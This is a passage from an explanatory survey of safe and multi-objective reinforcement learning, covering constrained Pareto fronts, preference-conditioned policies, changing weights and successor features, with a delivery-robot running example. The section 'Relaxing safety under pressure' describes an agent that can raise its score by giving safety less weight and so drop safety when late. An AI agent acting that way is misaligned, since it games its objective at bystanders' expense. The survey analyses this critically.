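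Choosing the limit is difficult too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a limit of 20 on every task left all the methods with almost no reward in two tasks, pushing an object and pressing buttons. Some trained policies also exceeded the limit. One method, which had access to the true costs and adjusted the penalty on them during training, ended at 20.78 in a running task and 20.70 in a navigation task. Another reached 28.21 in the pushing task. An owner who can't accept more than 20 needs to train for a lower limit and then measure the result.

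### Why removing unsafe policies is not enough

A designer who deletes every computed policy that exceeds a limit can lose policies that would be useful in a mixture. With a limit of 2.7 incidents, only C and D would remain from the convex coverage set of A, B, C and D, and the robot would make at most five deliveries. The best mixture within the limit includes B and achieves 7.55 deliveries.

Another problem arises when there are several performance objectives. Suppose the owner also wants to save energy and allows two incidents per shift:

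| Policy | Deliveries | Energy used | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| H | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| J | 5 | 3 | 1 |

G makes more deliveries than H and uses less energy, so H isn't on the Pareto front for deliveries and energy. If the designer computes that front first and then removes G for being unsafe, only J remains. But H meets the limit and makes three more deliveries than J. The owner should be able to choose between H and J.

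Li and colleagues define the safe Pareto front as the set of policies that meet every limit and are not dominated by any other policy that meets them. Kim and colleagues use the same idea but call it the constrained-Pareto front.

The designer could also have kept H by treating incidents as a third objective when computing the front, because H causes fewer incidents than G. Filtering that larger front works if it includes mixtures, since any policy that dominates a safe policy on all three objectives must also be safe. But the algorithm then also has to find many policies that are much more dangerous, or much more cautious, than the owner needs.

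### One policy for many limits

If the owner can mix policies, the convex coverage set is enough to find the best option for every limit. The robot can average at most 0, 5, 8 and 10 deliveries at limits of 0, 1, 3 and 8 incidents, and the maximum rises linearly between those limits. The slopes are 5, 1.5 and 0.4 deliveries per incident, the same break-even rates as before.

A planner can also compute this curve directly by extending value iteration, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones. Instead of one value for each state s, it stores a value for each state and each remaining budget b of expected safety cost:

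V(s, b) = the highest E[r + γV(s′, b′)] over actions and future budgets b′, subject to E[c + γb′] ≤ b

Here c is the safety cost of the current step. The planner may give different next states different budgets, as long as their average fits within the remaining budget. This corrects the error in the earlier planning example, where an agent applied the same limit to two branches separately. The planner can accept more risk on one branch if it takes less on the other. Once the table is complete, a user who changes the limit only has to look up another entry.

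For larger problems, a neural network can take the limit as an input, much as a preference-conditioned network takes the weights. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that simply adding this input works badly if the robot trains with only a few limits. Their method, CCPO, adds two components. The first splits every forecast, whether of reward or of cost, into a part that depends on the situation and a part that depends on the limit d:

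Q(s, a, d) = ψ(s, a) · z(d)

The network learns the features ψ from all its experience and only has to work out how the vector z changes with the limit. The second component uses these forecasts to improve the policy for limits that the robot has never trained with:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp((reward forecast − λ × cost forecast)/η)

For each limit, the algorithm calculates the penalty weight λ that keeps the expected cost within that limit, while η keeps the new policy close to the old one. It then trains the network to imitate the improved policies for all the limits at once.

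Yao and colleagues trained simulated robots with cost limits of 20, 40 and 60, then tested them with 13 limits from 10 to 70. One comparison method simply took the limit as an extra input. Two others blended the outputs of separate policies trained for the nearest limits. The table shows the average cost above the limit.

| Task | CCPO | Limit as plain input | Blended, PPO training | Blended, TRPO training |
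|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.59 | 5.32 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Car, circling | 1.60 | 12.18 | 9.09 | 7.84 |
| Drone, circling | 0.32 | 13.24 | 0.45 | 6.55 |
| Drone, running | 0.23 | 8.66 | 9.46 | 47.97 |
| Ant, running | 3.13 | 8.47 | 5.16 | 0.22 |

CCPO was the safest in four of the five tasks. Blending is also a weaker method than mixing B and C. With mixing, the robot picks one policy at random for a whole shift, so its expected cost is the average of the two costs. Blending averages the policies' steering commands, so the robot may do something neither policy would do, such as drive straight at an obstacle that one would pass on the left and the other on the right.

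Using six training limits instead of three reduced the TRPO blend's average excess only from 16.72 to 12.49, compared with 0.69 for CCPO with three. That comparison left out the ant, where the blend had done best. Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on the excess that shrinks as the number of training limits grows, assuming that z(d) is close to a polynomial.

Later methods learn adjustable policies from recorded data. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains several policies and, in each state, chooses the most rewarding one whose predicted cost fits the remaining budget. It stayed within the loosest limits tested (30 and 60) on 33 tasks, compared with 22 for an earlier method. It stayed within the tightest limits (5 and 10) on only 18. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a single policy and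 uses the user's limit to determine how much reward to request from it. This was the only method in its comparison to meet a limit of 20 on every task. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines reward requests with a penalty on cost that adjusts during training.

Limits can also carry over to new tasks. The policy in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) receives the remaining cost budget as an input at every step. After training on many tasks, it adapts to an unfamiliar one from its recent experience, without changing the network's parameters.

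### Training for several objectives within limits

When an owner wants deliveries, low energy use and a limit on incidents, the objectives can interfere with each other during training. Training adjusts a policy network's parameters in small steps, and each objective has a gradient, the direction of change that improves it fastest. Suppose a network has two parameters, with gradients of (4, 1) for deliveries and (−1, 1) for energy saving. A small step along their sum, (3, 2), improves deliveries but increases energy use. A small step along (0, 1) would improve both.

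LP3, an early method for this setting, comes from *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* by Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022). It treats each limit as another objective and adjusts that objective's weight to keep the cost down. Kim and colleagues' algorithm, CoMOGA, avoids adjusting these weights by turning the objectives into constraints as well. It searches for the smallest parameter change that improves every objective by an amount proportional to its weight and keeps every predicted cost within its limit. If the current policy already breaks a limit, that step only repairs the violation. CoMOGA then trains one preference-conditioned network to reproduce the improved policies for all the weights.

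Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on simulated two-legged and four-legged robots that had to follow speed commands and save energy. CoMOGA met all the limits on balance, body height and footstep timing, and had the largest hypervolume on both robots. It also had the largest hypervolume in four navigation tasks, where LP3 broke a limit at least once. Replacing CoMOGA's method for handling limits with an adjustable penalty made the constrained quantities unstable. Replacing its method for handling objectives with a weighted sum kept the robots within the limits but reduced hypervolume.

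Moving along a Pareto front always means losing on one objective to gain on another. The ban on making any objective worse therefore prevents a policy that reaches the front early from moving to a different trade-off. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may cover only a narrow part of the front.

In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method that alternates between objectives and costs. If the estimated costs are within their limits plus a small tolerance, the algorithm improves the objectives. Otherwise, it picks one cost that is over its limit and reduces it. In a simulated walking task with a cost limit of 1.5, their method scored more than 600 for movement and 800 for height, compared with about 250 and 800 for LP3.

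Gu and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows a small expected excess over the safety limit. This excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training rounds. The guarantee applies to a final policy drawn at random from the rounds that passed the check, not to the policies the robot runs while learning. In most of their experiments, the algorithm didn't start correcting violations until after 40 epochs of training.

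In another experiment, on a simulated running robot, using the same safety cost as both a limit and an objective improved safety and reward more than using it only as a limit did. With only a limit, the policy tends to stay close to the boundary, where small errors repeatedly cause violations that it must stop and repair. Giving safety some weight in the objective keeps the policy further inside the limit.

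### Doing at least as well as an existing policy

A user who can't say how many incidents are acceptable may still be satisfied with the current policy. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) uses that policy's performance as the limit. Its algorithms use data recorded under the current policy, and weights set by the user, to look for a policy that scores better on the weighted sum without doing worse on any objective. The user also chooses how much risk to accept that the new policy will do worse on some objective.

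One algorithm, S-OPT, estimates a model from the data and changes the policy most where the data are plentiful. In every state, the new choice of actions must also look at least as good as the old one on each objective. The other, H-OPT, estimates a new policy's returns by reweighting the recorded runs and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It accepts the new policy only if every reduced estimate is at least as high as the old policy's performance.

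Satija and colleagues tested S-OPT and H-OPT on 100 random grid worlds where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid pits. A trial counted as a failure if the new policy did worse than the old one on either objective. Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, however much data it had. With an accepted risk of 10%, H-OPT and a cautiously tuned S-OPT failed less than 10% of the time, even with only ten recorded runs. The proven guarantee for S-OPT is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, even the most cautious setting allows a loss as large as the highest value any policy could have.

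They also used hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One objective rewarded survival, and the other penalised treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data. The table shows estimated results for the clinicians and for two sets of weights.

| Policy | Weights (survival, common treatment) | Survival score | Rare-treatment penalty |
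|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | none | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum | (1, 0) | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| S-OPT | (1, 0) | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Weighted sum | (1, 1) | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| S-OPT | (1, 1) | 86.77 | 2.53 |

When the user forgot to give rare treatments any weight, the weighted sum doubled the penalty, while S-OPT kept it at the clinicians' level. But S-OPT missed a much better policy when only survival counted. The policy it found with equal weights also satisfies both limits and scores 20 points higher on survival. Satija and colleagues do not claim that their policies are optimal, and they warn that the scores are estimates from records, so none of these policies is ready for use on patients.

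### Staying within the limit while learning

A robot that learns in a real warehouse can break a limit during training. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published algorithms that, with high probability, keep every policy the robot runs during learning within the limits. Their main algorithm, CSTRL, must be given a policy whose expected costs are strictly below the limits, along with the values of those costs. For the delivery robot, the parked policy D would work. A truck on a motorway can't just stop, but Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits could serve for driving.

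CSTRL counts how often the robot has tried each action in each state and calculates margins of error that shrink as the counts grow. Each round then has four steps:

1. Add the margin to each estimated reward and shift the policy towards actions that look good on this optimistic view. This leads the robot to try actions it knows little about.
2. Adjust the policy so that it could meet the limits if costs were at the low end of their margins. If this is impossible, run the known safe policy.
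3. Calculate a pessimistic cost U for the adjusted policy, using the high end of the cost margins and the worst plausible model of the environment.
4. Before the episode begins, choose at random between the safe policy and the new one, so that the average cost stays within the limit even if U is correct.

With one limit d and a safe policy whose cost is s, the probability of choosing the safe policy when U is above d is

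ψ = (U − d)/(U − s)

Suppose the limit is 2.7 incidents, policy C is the safe policy, and B is the new policy to try. With little data, the pessimistic estimate for B might be six incidents. The robot then runs C with probability 3.3/5 = 0.66. If more data brought the estimate down to B's true value of three, the probability would fall to 0.3/2 = 0.15, which is the earlier mixture of B and C.

"Zero violation" therefore means only that the average cost over the random choice of policy stays within the limit. The robot may still run a policy that exceeds it. In the first episode, that policy picks every action uniformly at random. If an episode has 100 steps and each can cause at most one incident, the robot starts with C with probability 0.983 and acts randomly otherwise. The average cost is at most 2.7, but the limit doesn't protect a bystander in the 1.7% of cases where the robot acts randomly.

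CSTRL chooses between performance objectives using the smooth Chebyshev rule from the previous section, with the ideal outcome calculated from safe policies only. Li and colleagues prove that the rule then covers the whole safe Pareto front, just as it covers the ordinary front without limits. In each round, the algorithm also runs one extra policy per objective to estimate the ideal outcome, and these policies meet the limits too. At the end, it averages how often the main policies took each action in each state and returns a single policy with those frequencies.

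After T rounds, the returned policy's score is within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the best safe score, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many rounds. The main term in the bound also contains the factor

(largest possible cost)²/(d − s)²

Halving the safe policy's margin below the limit quadruples this factor, so the same guarantee takes about 16 times as many rounds. The bound also grows with the number of states to the power 1.5, so doubling the number of states takes about eight times as many rounds. The results cover only problems with finitely many states and actions, and the paper reports no experiments, so it's unclear how much training a real robot would need.

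CSTRL has to explore again whenever the user changes the weights. A second version, PF-CSTRL, explores once without any weights and rewards the robot for visiting situations where its estimates are uncertain. It can then use the stored data to calculate a safe policy for any weights. With T exploration episodes and K rounds of calculation, the gap is proportional to 1/√T + 1/√K, so the user can reduce the second term by running more rounds of calculation, without exploring again.

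If the designer has a safe policy but doesn't know its costs, the robot can first run that policy until the estimated costs are clearly below the limits. Every policy the robot runs still meets the limits. If the designer has no safe policy, the robot has to find one by trial and error, and it may break the limits while doing so. The total amount by which it exceeds them is at most the largest possible cost per episode times the number of episodes in this search, and it stops growing once the search ends.

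## Adapting when the weights change during operation

When the weights change, a robot with a complete coverage set only has to look up another policy. Often there is no time to compute that set in advance, so the robot has to learn while it operates, and the weights may change again before it has finished learning.

### Starting from the best stored policy

Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that later work builds on. When the weights change from **w** to **w**′, the agent stores the policy it learned for **w** together with its value vector. It then scores every stored vector with the new weights:

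starting policy = the stored policy with the highest **w**′ · **V**

When the weights change, the agent starts from the stored policy that does best under the new weights, keeps learning, and stores the result at the next change. There are infinitely many possible weights, but a few policies may cover them well. Natarajan and Tadepalli showed this in network routing and in a version of Buridan's ass, the puzzle about a donkey that can't decide between two piles of hay.

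For example, a delivery robot has already learned policies A, B, C and D when the penalty for an incident rises from one delivery to two. B's score drops from 5 to 2, but C's drops only from 4 to 3, so the robot switches from B to C without any new learning. Its expected incidents fall from three per shift to one. If it had never learned C, it would start learning from B, which still scores higher than A (−6) or staying parked (0). A robot learning from scratch would instead begin by trying actions at random.

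The method works only while the stored value vectors are accurate. If a busy season doubled the incidents under every policy, then at a penalty of 1 per incident, B would score 2 and C would score 3. The robot should switch to C even though nobody has changed the weights, but its stored vectors still give B a score of 5 and C a score of 4. *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu, 2023) divides the possible weights into regions and keeps one "steppingstone" policy for each. It selects each policy for stable behaviour rather than for the highest score under one set of weights, and the agent restarts from that policy when the weights or the environment change. The algorithm did significantly better than two established ones when the environment changed, and about as well when it didn't.

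### The Minecart experiments

Natarajan and Tadepalli stored their forecasts in tables, which limits the method to small problems. Abels and colleagues extended it to neural networks and tested it in Minecart, the ore-digging task described earlier. The cart's only input is images. It can accelerate, brake, turn left or right, dig, or do nothing. It earns nothing for its ore until it returns to the base, and it burns fuel at every step, and more when it accelerates or digs.

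The weights act as the day's prices for the two ores and for fuel. Two of the five mines yield a single ore and the other three yield both. Because the cart has limited room, a mixed load wastes space when one ore is worth much more than the other. Seven policies are each best for some combination of prices. If fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing, as with the parked delivery robot.

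In the sudden version of the test, prices jumped to new random values every 50,000 steps. In the gradual version, they moved in a straight line towards a random target over ten episodes, then set off towards another. Abels and colleagues compared three main approaches:

- **Baseline:** one network, which trains only for the current weights.
- **Separate networks:** the store-and-restart method. The agent copies the stored network that scores best under the new weights and trains the copy. It keeps the result only if it is the best policy for some weights met so far, and deletes any network that this makes redundant.
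- **Conditioned network:** a single preference-conditioned network. It trains on each remembered step twice, once for the current weights and once for randomly chosen earlier weights. The first update helps it adapt quickly, and the second keeps it from losing old policies.

All three learn by replaying past steps from a memory. An ordinary memory discards the oldest steps first, so after a long spell of high prices for one ore, it holds little except steps from trips to fetch that ore. A network that then has to learn to fetch the other ore has few useful examples.

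Diverse experience replay reserves half of its memory for varied episodes. When an old episode leaves the ordinary half, the algorithm compares its total reward vector with those in the diverse half and discards the episodes whose vectors lie closest to their neighbours. A delivery robot using this method would keep records of a few fast, dangerous shifts even after months of careful ones. The algorithm keeps or discards whole episodes because a gap in the record could separate an action from its later reward, as in a mining task where digging is rewarded only at the sale.

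The table gives the mean regret per episode over the last 250,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. Lower is better.

| Method | Sudden, ordinary memory | Sudden, diverse memory | Gradual, ordinary memory | Gradual, diverse memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| Separate networks | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
| Conditioned network | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
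| Conditioned, current weights only | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Conditioned, random earlier weights only | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

When the weights changed suddenly, the baseline had to relearn its policy each time. The conditioned network with diverse memory cut regret by 75%, from 0.275 to 0.068, and needed both components to do so. Separate networks took longer but did equally well by the end, because 50,000 steps gave each one enough time to produce accurate forecasts.

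With gradual changes, separate networks did much worse than the baseline. The agent kept old policies with inflated forecasts, as described earlier, and repeatedly restarted from these bad choices. The baseline settled on one policy for all weights, with mediocre but steady results. The conditioned network did not require choosing between stored policies, and each change of weights gave it more varied training experience. Diverse memory hardly helped it because the recent past already contained a wide range of prices.

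The last two rows show why the conditioned network trains on both the current objective weights and randomly chosen earlier ones. When it trained only on the current weights, it forgot its old policies between sudden changes and did worse than the baseline, unless the diverse memory prevented this. When it trained only on random earlier weights, it trained too little for the current ones.

Minecart has no safety objective, and the carts still took a random action on one step in twenty at the end of training. A hospital robot couldn't explore like that and would need one of the methods that keep safety violations within a limit during learning.

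### Later improvements

*In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Terekhov and Gulcehre, 2024) compares ways of feeding the weights into a network. In Minecart, networks with several bodies did best, followed by hypernetworks, in which one network generates the parameters of another. Networks that merge the weights with the state came last. All the methods solved the submarine treasure game, so it is too easy to show which designs are better.

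Varied training also helps outside games. In *Dynamic Preference Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Internet Network Management*, Heo (2025) found that agents trained on changing weights handled various preferences significantly better than agents trained on fixed weights. Bonin and colleagues tested different rules for storing, dividing and discarding experience and found that none did harm. The harm they measured came from changing the weights attached to the stored steps, which diverse experience replay doesn't do.

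Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023), in *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, include the preferences in the state and model how they change, so the agent can plan for future changes. Such planning can work against safety. A robot that expects the penalty for an incident to triple at noon has a reason to finish its risky deliveries in the morning. This is sensible if the corridors are emptier in the morning, but not if the penalty rises only because a manager has changed their mind about the same danger.

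A conditioned network may also fail to respond to new weights. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) ran trained agents with 30 sets of weights and measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. The correlation ranges from 1, where a higher weight always brings a higher return, to −1, where it always brings a lower one. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87. When the weights shifted halfway through a game from dropping pieces fast and making combinations to rotating pieces, the agent began rotating far more after a short delay, with no retraining. But in Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so giving it more weight tended to lower its return.

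Expected utility didn't show this. In Snake, it was slightly higher for an agent that ignored the weights (1.99 against 1.97). Before a hospital relies on a safety weight, someone should therefore increase it and check that incidents go down.

### Weights from people

The simplest arrangement is for people to set the weights directly, as the users of Pathare and colleagues' truck do, or to write rules that change them. *Dynamic and Distributed Routing in IoT Networks based on Multi-Objective Q-Learning* (Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon, 2025) considers networks of small battery-powered devices, where an emergency alert has to get through reliably, while routine monitoring should save energy. An operator can choose the weights for both cases in advance and remains responsible for them.

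People find it hard to put their priorities into numbers. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than risk but can't say whether the weight should be 0.7 or 0.8. They infer the weights from behaviour. First they train an agent that can follow many different weights. Then they run it with randomly chosen weights, record the total rewards, and train a second network to infer the weights from those totals. Earlier methods had to train a new agent to test each guess, and this method was faster and more accurate than two of them.

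A person's behaviour gives only a rough estimate of their weights. Policy C is best for any weight between 1.5 and 5, so a person who acts as C does could hold any weight in that range. If conditions change, the best policy may differ across those weights.

The method also assumes that the demonstrator's behavior is nearly optimal for their own preferences. A clumsy courier who bumps into people while trying not to would look like one who doesn't mind bumping into them. Lu and colleagues made three-quarters of their training examples imperfect, but only by adding wasted time steps, and their demonstrators were trained agents. A robot could learn the wrong safety weight from hurried staff.

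Corrections may be a better source of weights than demonstrations, because a person who tells the robot to slow down is expressing a priority directly. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) suggests that an AI manager whose stakeholders' preferences keep changing could infer new weights from a few such corrections, but treats this as an open problem.

### An agent that infers its own weights

Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, go a step further with Dynamic Preference Inference. Nobody gives their agent any weights or shows it what to do. It estimates from its recent experience what should matter at the moment, in four steps:

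1. A network reads the last three states and produces a probability distribution over possible weights.
2. The agent draws eight candidates **w** from this distribution.
3. For each candidate, a second network forecasts the value vector **V**(s, **w**) of the policy that goes with it.
4. The agent adopts the candidate with the highest **w** · **V**(s, **w**) and acts on it.

Training favours weights that give the expected returns a high weighted sum and point in the same direction as those returns. A further term pulls the weights towards equal values unless there is strong evidence for unequal ones.

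Cao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person queueing for food. Early on, morality has the larger weight and the person waits. As the deadline approaches, morality and energy count equally. When time has almost run out, energy dominates and the person pushes in. In the simulated version, the agent can wait or jump ahead, and it receives a fairness penalty for jumping. Sudden events lengthen the queue, slow the service or drain the agent's energy. In a second task, a maze, deadlines shorten, hazards spread and energy consumption doubles.

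The table gives the average return and the percentage of successful episodes.

| Agent | Queue: return | Queue: success | Maze: return | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Weights set by simple rules | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | 0% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| Trained only to succeed | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |
| Trained only for return | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | 0% |
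| Told about events, with detailed rules | 14.4 | 49% | 40.3 | 63% |

Dynamic Preference Inference clearly beat fixed weights and simple rules, and it also earned more reward than they did in the first eight steps after an event in the queue. It was the only agent without inside information that did reasonably well on both measures. But an agent trained only to succeed did so more often, and one with detailed human-written rules did better on all four counts. In a simulated running task, such rules achieved almost 100% success, compared with 81% for inferred weights.

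An agent in the queue succeeds if it gets the food, even by pushing in, so the success rate doesn't show whether the agent adapted well or merely gave up on fairness.

### Relaxing safety under pressure

A delivery robot would make the same change if it gave safety less weight because it was running late. If the penalty per incident fell from 2 to 0.3, the robot would switch from policy C to policy A, and its expected incidents would rise from one to eight per shift.

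The selection rule makes this more likely. For a forecast of five deliveries and one incident, equal weights give a score of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. Weights of 0.9 on deliveries and 0.1 on safety give 4.4. An incident can only lower the score, so the agent can always improve its score by giving incidents less weight. Cao and colleagues liken the rule to the envelope update described earlier, but that update scores every option with the user's weights, while this rule scores each candidate with the candidate's own weights.

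The pull towards equal weights counteracts this tendency, and the agent doesn't always show it. In one maze episode, the agent kept further away from hazards after they had spread. But another part of the training, in Cao and colleagues' words, "discourages caring about objectives that are unattainable at the moment". A robot that is running late and can't be both punctual and safe may treat safety as the unattainable objective and drop it.

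Priorities may need to shift because no fixed weights worked well both before and after an event in the queue. However, an agent with fixed priorities can still learn to take a shorter route when it is late and to slow down when people are near, if its state includes the time left and the crowd in the corridor. The agent trained only to succeed coped with the events even though its goal never changed. An injury is just as serious when the robot has a deadline, even though the deadline changes what the robot can achieve.

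*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a walking robot that carries loose boxes on its back. The robot adjusts how it weights progress against keeping the boxes in place, while its overall goal stays fixed. The team first trained a policy that takes the weights as input, for all weightings of the two objectives. They then froze it and trained a second network to reset the weights every 0.08 seconds, using only the robot's sense of its own movement. People had fixed the second network's reward in advance, and dropping a box ended the episode, so the network couldn't improve its score by ignoring the boxes.

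In a test on a steep slope, the reward weight for the boxes was between 0.5 and 0.7 as the robot set off on flat ground. It rose to about 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down, so the robot was more careful on the slope. In real trials, the robot succeeded 68 times out of 80, compared with 54 for a policy trained with fixed reward weights.

It is less certain that the constant adjustment produced the gain. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 70% of trials on average with the adjuster, compared with 74% with the best fixed weights, picked in hindsight for each terrain and load. The adjuster's main benefit may be that nobody has to search for those weights.

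A designer who wants some of this flexibility could let the agent adjust the weight on incidents, but only above a floor. With a floor of 2, the delivery robot could choose C or D but not A or B. Like any weight, the floor controls incidents only indirectly, so it works best together with a limit on the incidents themselves.

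## Combining old policies for new trade-offs and new tasks

A robot that restarts from its best stored policy, as Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed, follows one old policy at a time. If it has one policy that works well in a crowded lobby and another that is quick in an empty basement, a combined policy could use each where it does best. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) showed how to do this without first training a new policy in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. The robot needs forecasts that it can rescore for any weights, and a rule for choosing between them.

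### Successor features

The designer starts with a list of features, which are numbers that describe what happens at each step. For the delivery robot, one feature could be 1 when it hands over a parcel, another −1 when it causes an incident, and a third the number of metres driven. A task is then a set of weights on the features **φ**, and its reward at each step is

r = **w** · **φ**

The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these numbers if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards:

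**ψ**(s, a) = E[**φ**₁ + γ**φ**₂ + γ²**φ**₃ + …]

As with a value vector, the policy's predicted return on any task is **w** · **ψ**(s, a), so the robot can evaluate an old policy on a new task without running it again.

If the features are the objectives, a policy's successor features are its value vector. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, show that the two lines of research solve the same problem, so an algorithm for one also works for the other. The features can also include quantities that no current objective uses. If the robot has kept totals for metres driven, its owner can later add a penalty for tyre wear and rescore every stored policy at once. If nobody states the weights for a new task, the robot can use ordinary regression to estimate them from the rewards it receives.

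The designer still has to choose the features in advance, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they may miss important aspects of the environment. For example, a feature that only counts incidents does not distinguish a scratched shelf from a bruised child.

### Acting on the best forecast

Generalised policy improvement is the rule for combining the stored policies. In every state, the robot looks at each stored policy's forecast for each action, scores them all with the current weights, and takes the action with the highest score:

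chosen action = the a with the highest **w** · **ψ**ᵢ(s, a) over all stored policies i

Suppose a robot's errand has two legs. On the first, driving fast earns (5, −4), meaning five deliveries and four expected incidents, and driving slowly earns (2.5, −0.5). The second leg has fewer people around, so driving fast earns (5, −1), while driving slowly still earns (2.5, −0.5). The robot has stored two policies, always fast and always slow. If an incident counts as much as one delivery, always fast scores 10 − 5 = 5 and always slow scores 5 − 1 = 4.

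At the start of the errand, the robot has four forecasts, ignoring discounting:

| Action on the first leg | Followed by always fast | Score | Followed by always slow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, −5) | 5 | (7.5, −4.5) | 3 |
| Slow | (7.5, −1.5) | 6 | (5, −1) | 4 |

The highest score is 6, so the robot drives slowly on the first leg. On the second leg, driving fast scores 4 and driving slowly scores 2, so it speeds up. The combined policy scores 6, more than either stored policy, although the robot never trained for it.

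In this errand, the forecasts for the always-fast policy would have been enough alone, because they already cover driving slowly once and then fast. Storing more policies helps when an action leads somewhere that only one of them handles well. If a short cut ran through a busy ward, a robot with only the fast policy would avoid it, but with the slow policy also stored, it could take the short cut and drive through the ward slowly.

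### Why the combination can't score worse

If the forecasts are exact, the combined policy scores at least as high as every stored policy, whatever the starting state. The proof compares the policies one step at a time.

Let M(s, a) be the highest score that any stored policy forecasts for action a in state s. Suppose the robot takes action a, earns r and arrives in state s′. Stored policy i would now take its own preferred action, which can't have a higher forecast than the best one available in s′. Therefore

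r + γE[highest M(s′, b) over actions b] ≥ r + γE[policy i's forecast for its own action in s′]

The right side is policy i's forecast for taking a in s. The left side is the value of taking a, using the combined rule to choose the next action, and then following the stored policy with the highest forecast for that action. The inequality holds for every stored policy, so the left side is at least M(s, a).

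The same argument applies to every later step, so letting the combined rule choose one more action can't lower the score. What happens after k steps counts for at most γᵏ as much, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The robot's score is therefore still at least M(s, a) when it follows the combined rule at every step.

The proof holds even if the stored policies are poor, provided that the environment still behaves as it did when the robot learned the forecasts. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) identifies a second assumption, that there is only one decision maker. If two robots combine their old policies separately, each may choose a narrow corridor because its forecasts are based on the other robot behaving as before. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) extends the guarantee to games in which the players take turns.

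### What errors do to the guarantee

Real forecasts contain errors. If every forecast is within ε of the truth, Barreto and colleagues prove that

score of the combined policy ≥ score of the best stored policy − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and forecasts accurate to within 0.1 deliveries, the combined policy could score up to two deliveries less than the best stored policy. With γ = 0.99, it could score up to 20 less. These are the worst cases, and they are the same for the ordinary method of improving a single policy.

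Like Q-learning and the envelope update, the rule favours overly optimistic forecasts. In the errand, the always-slow policy has a forecast for driving fast on the first leg, even though it never does so. The correct forecast is (7.5, −4.5). If the robot has little experience of fast driving there and underestimates the incidents on that leg as 0.5 instead of four, the forecast becomes (7.5, −1). This scores 6.5, more than the correct choice, so the robot drives fast on both legs and causes five incidents instead of 1.5. The error comes from the cautious policy, whose forecasts are least reliable for the actions it avoids.

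Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by continuing to train whichever stored policy's forecast determined the action. This keeps an inflated forecast from determining actions indefinitely, but the correction is slow for rare injuries.

The method was tested in a building with four rooms, where an agent picked up or avoided three kinds of object on its way to a goal. The value of each kind changed at random every 20,000 steps, which created a sequence of 250 tasks. The method's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, whose return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. Versions that learned their features from the first 20 tasks also did well.

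In another test, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others. The features already measured the distance to all 12 targets, so each unfamiliar target required only a new set of weights. A target that the designers hadn't planned for would have been a harder test.

### Which policies to store

The guarantee compares the combined policy with the stored ones, which may all be poor for the new weights. Barreto and colleagues therefore also bound the gap to the best possible policy. If the stored policies are the best ones for their own weights, then

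gap ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (largest feature size × distance to the nearest trained weights + ε)

A robot can't do too badly on new weights if it has trained for similar ones. This suggests spreading the training over the possible weights, and storing a new policy only when its weights are far from those of the policies already stored.

Alegre and colleagues show that the gap is zero when the stored policies form a convex coverage set, because the set contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights and the combined policy is at least as good as that one. Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds the set using optimistic linear support, which trains new policies at the weights where stored policies tie. SFOLS learns successor features along with each policy.

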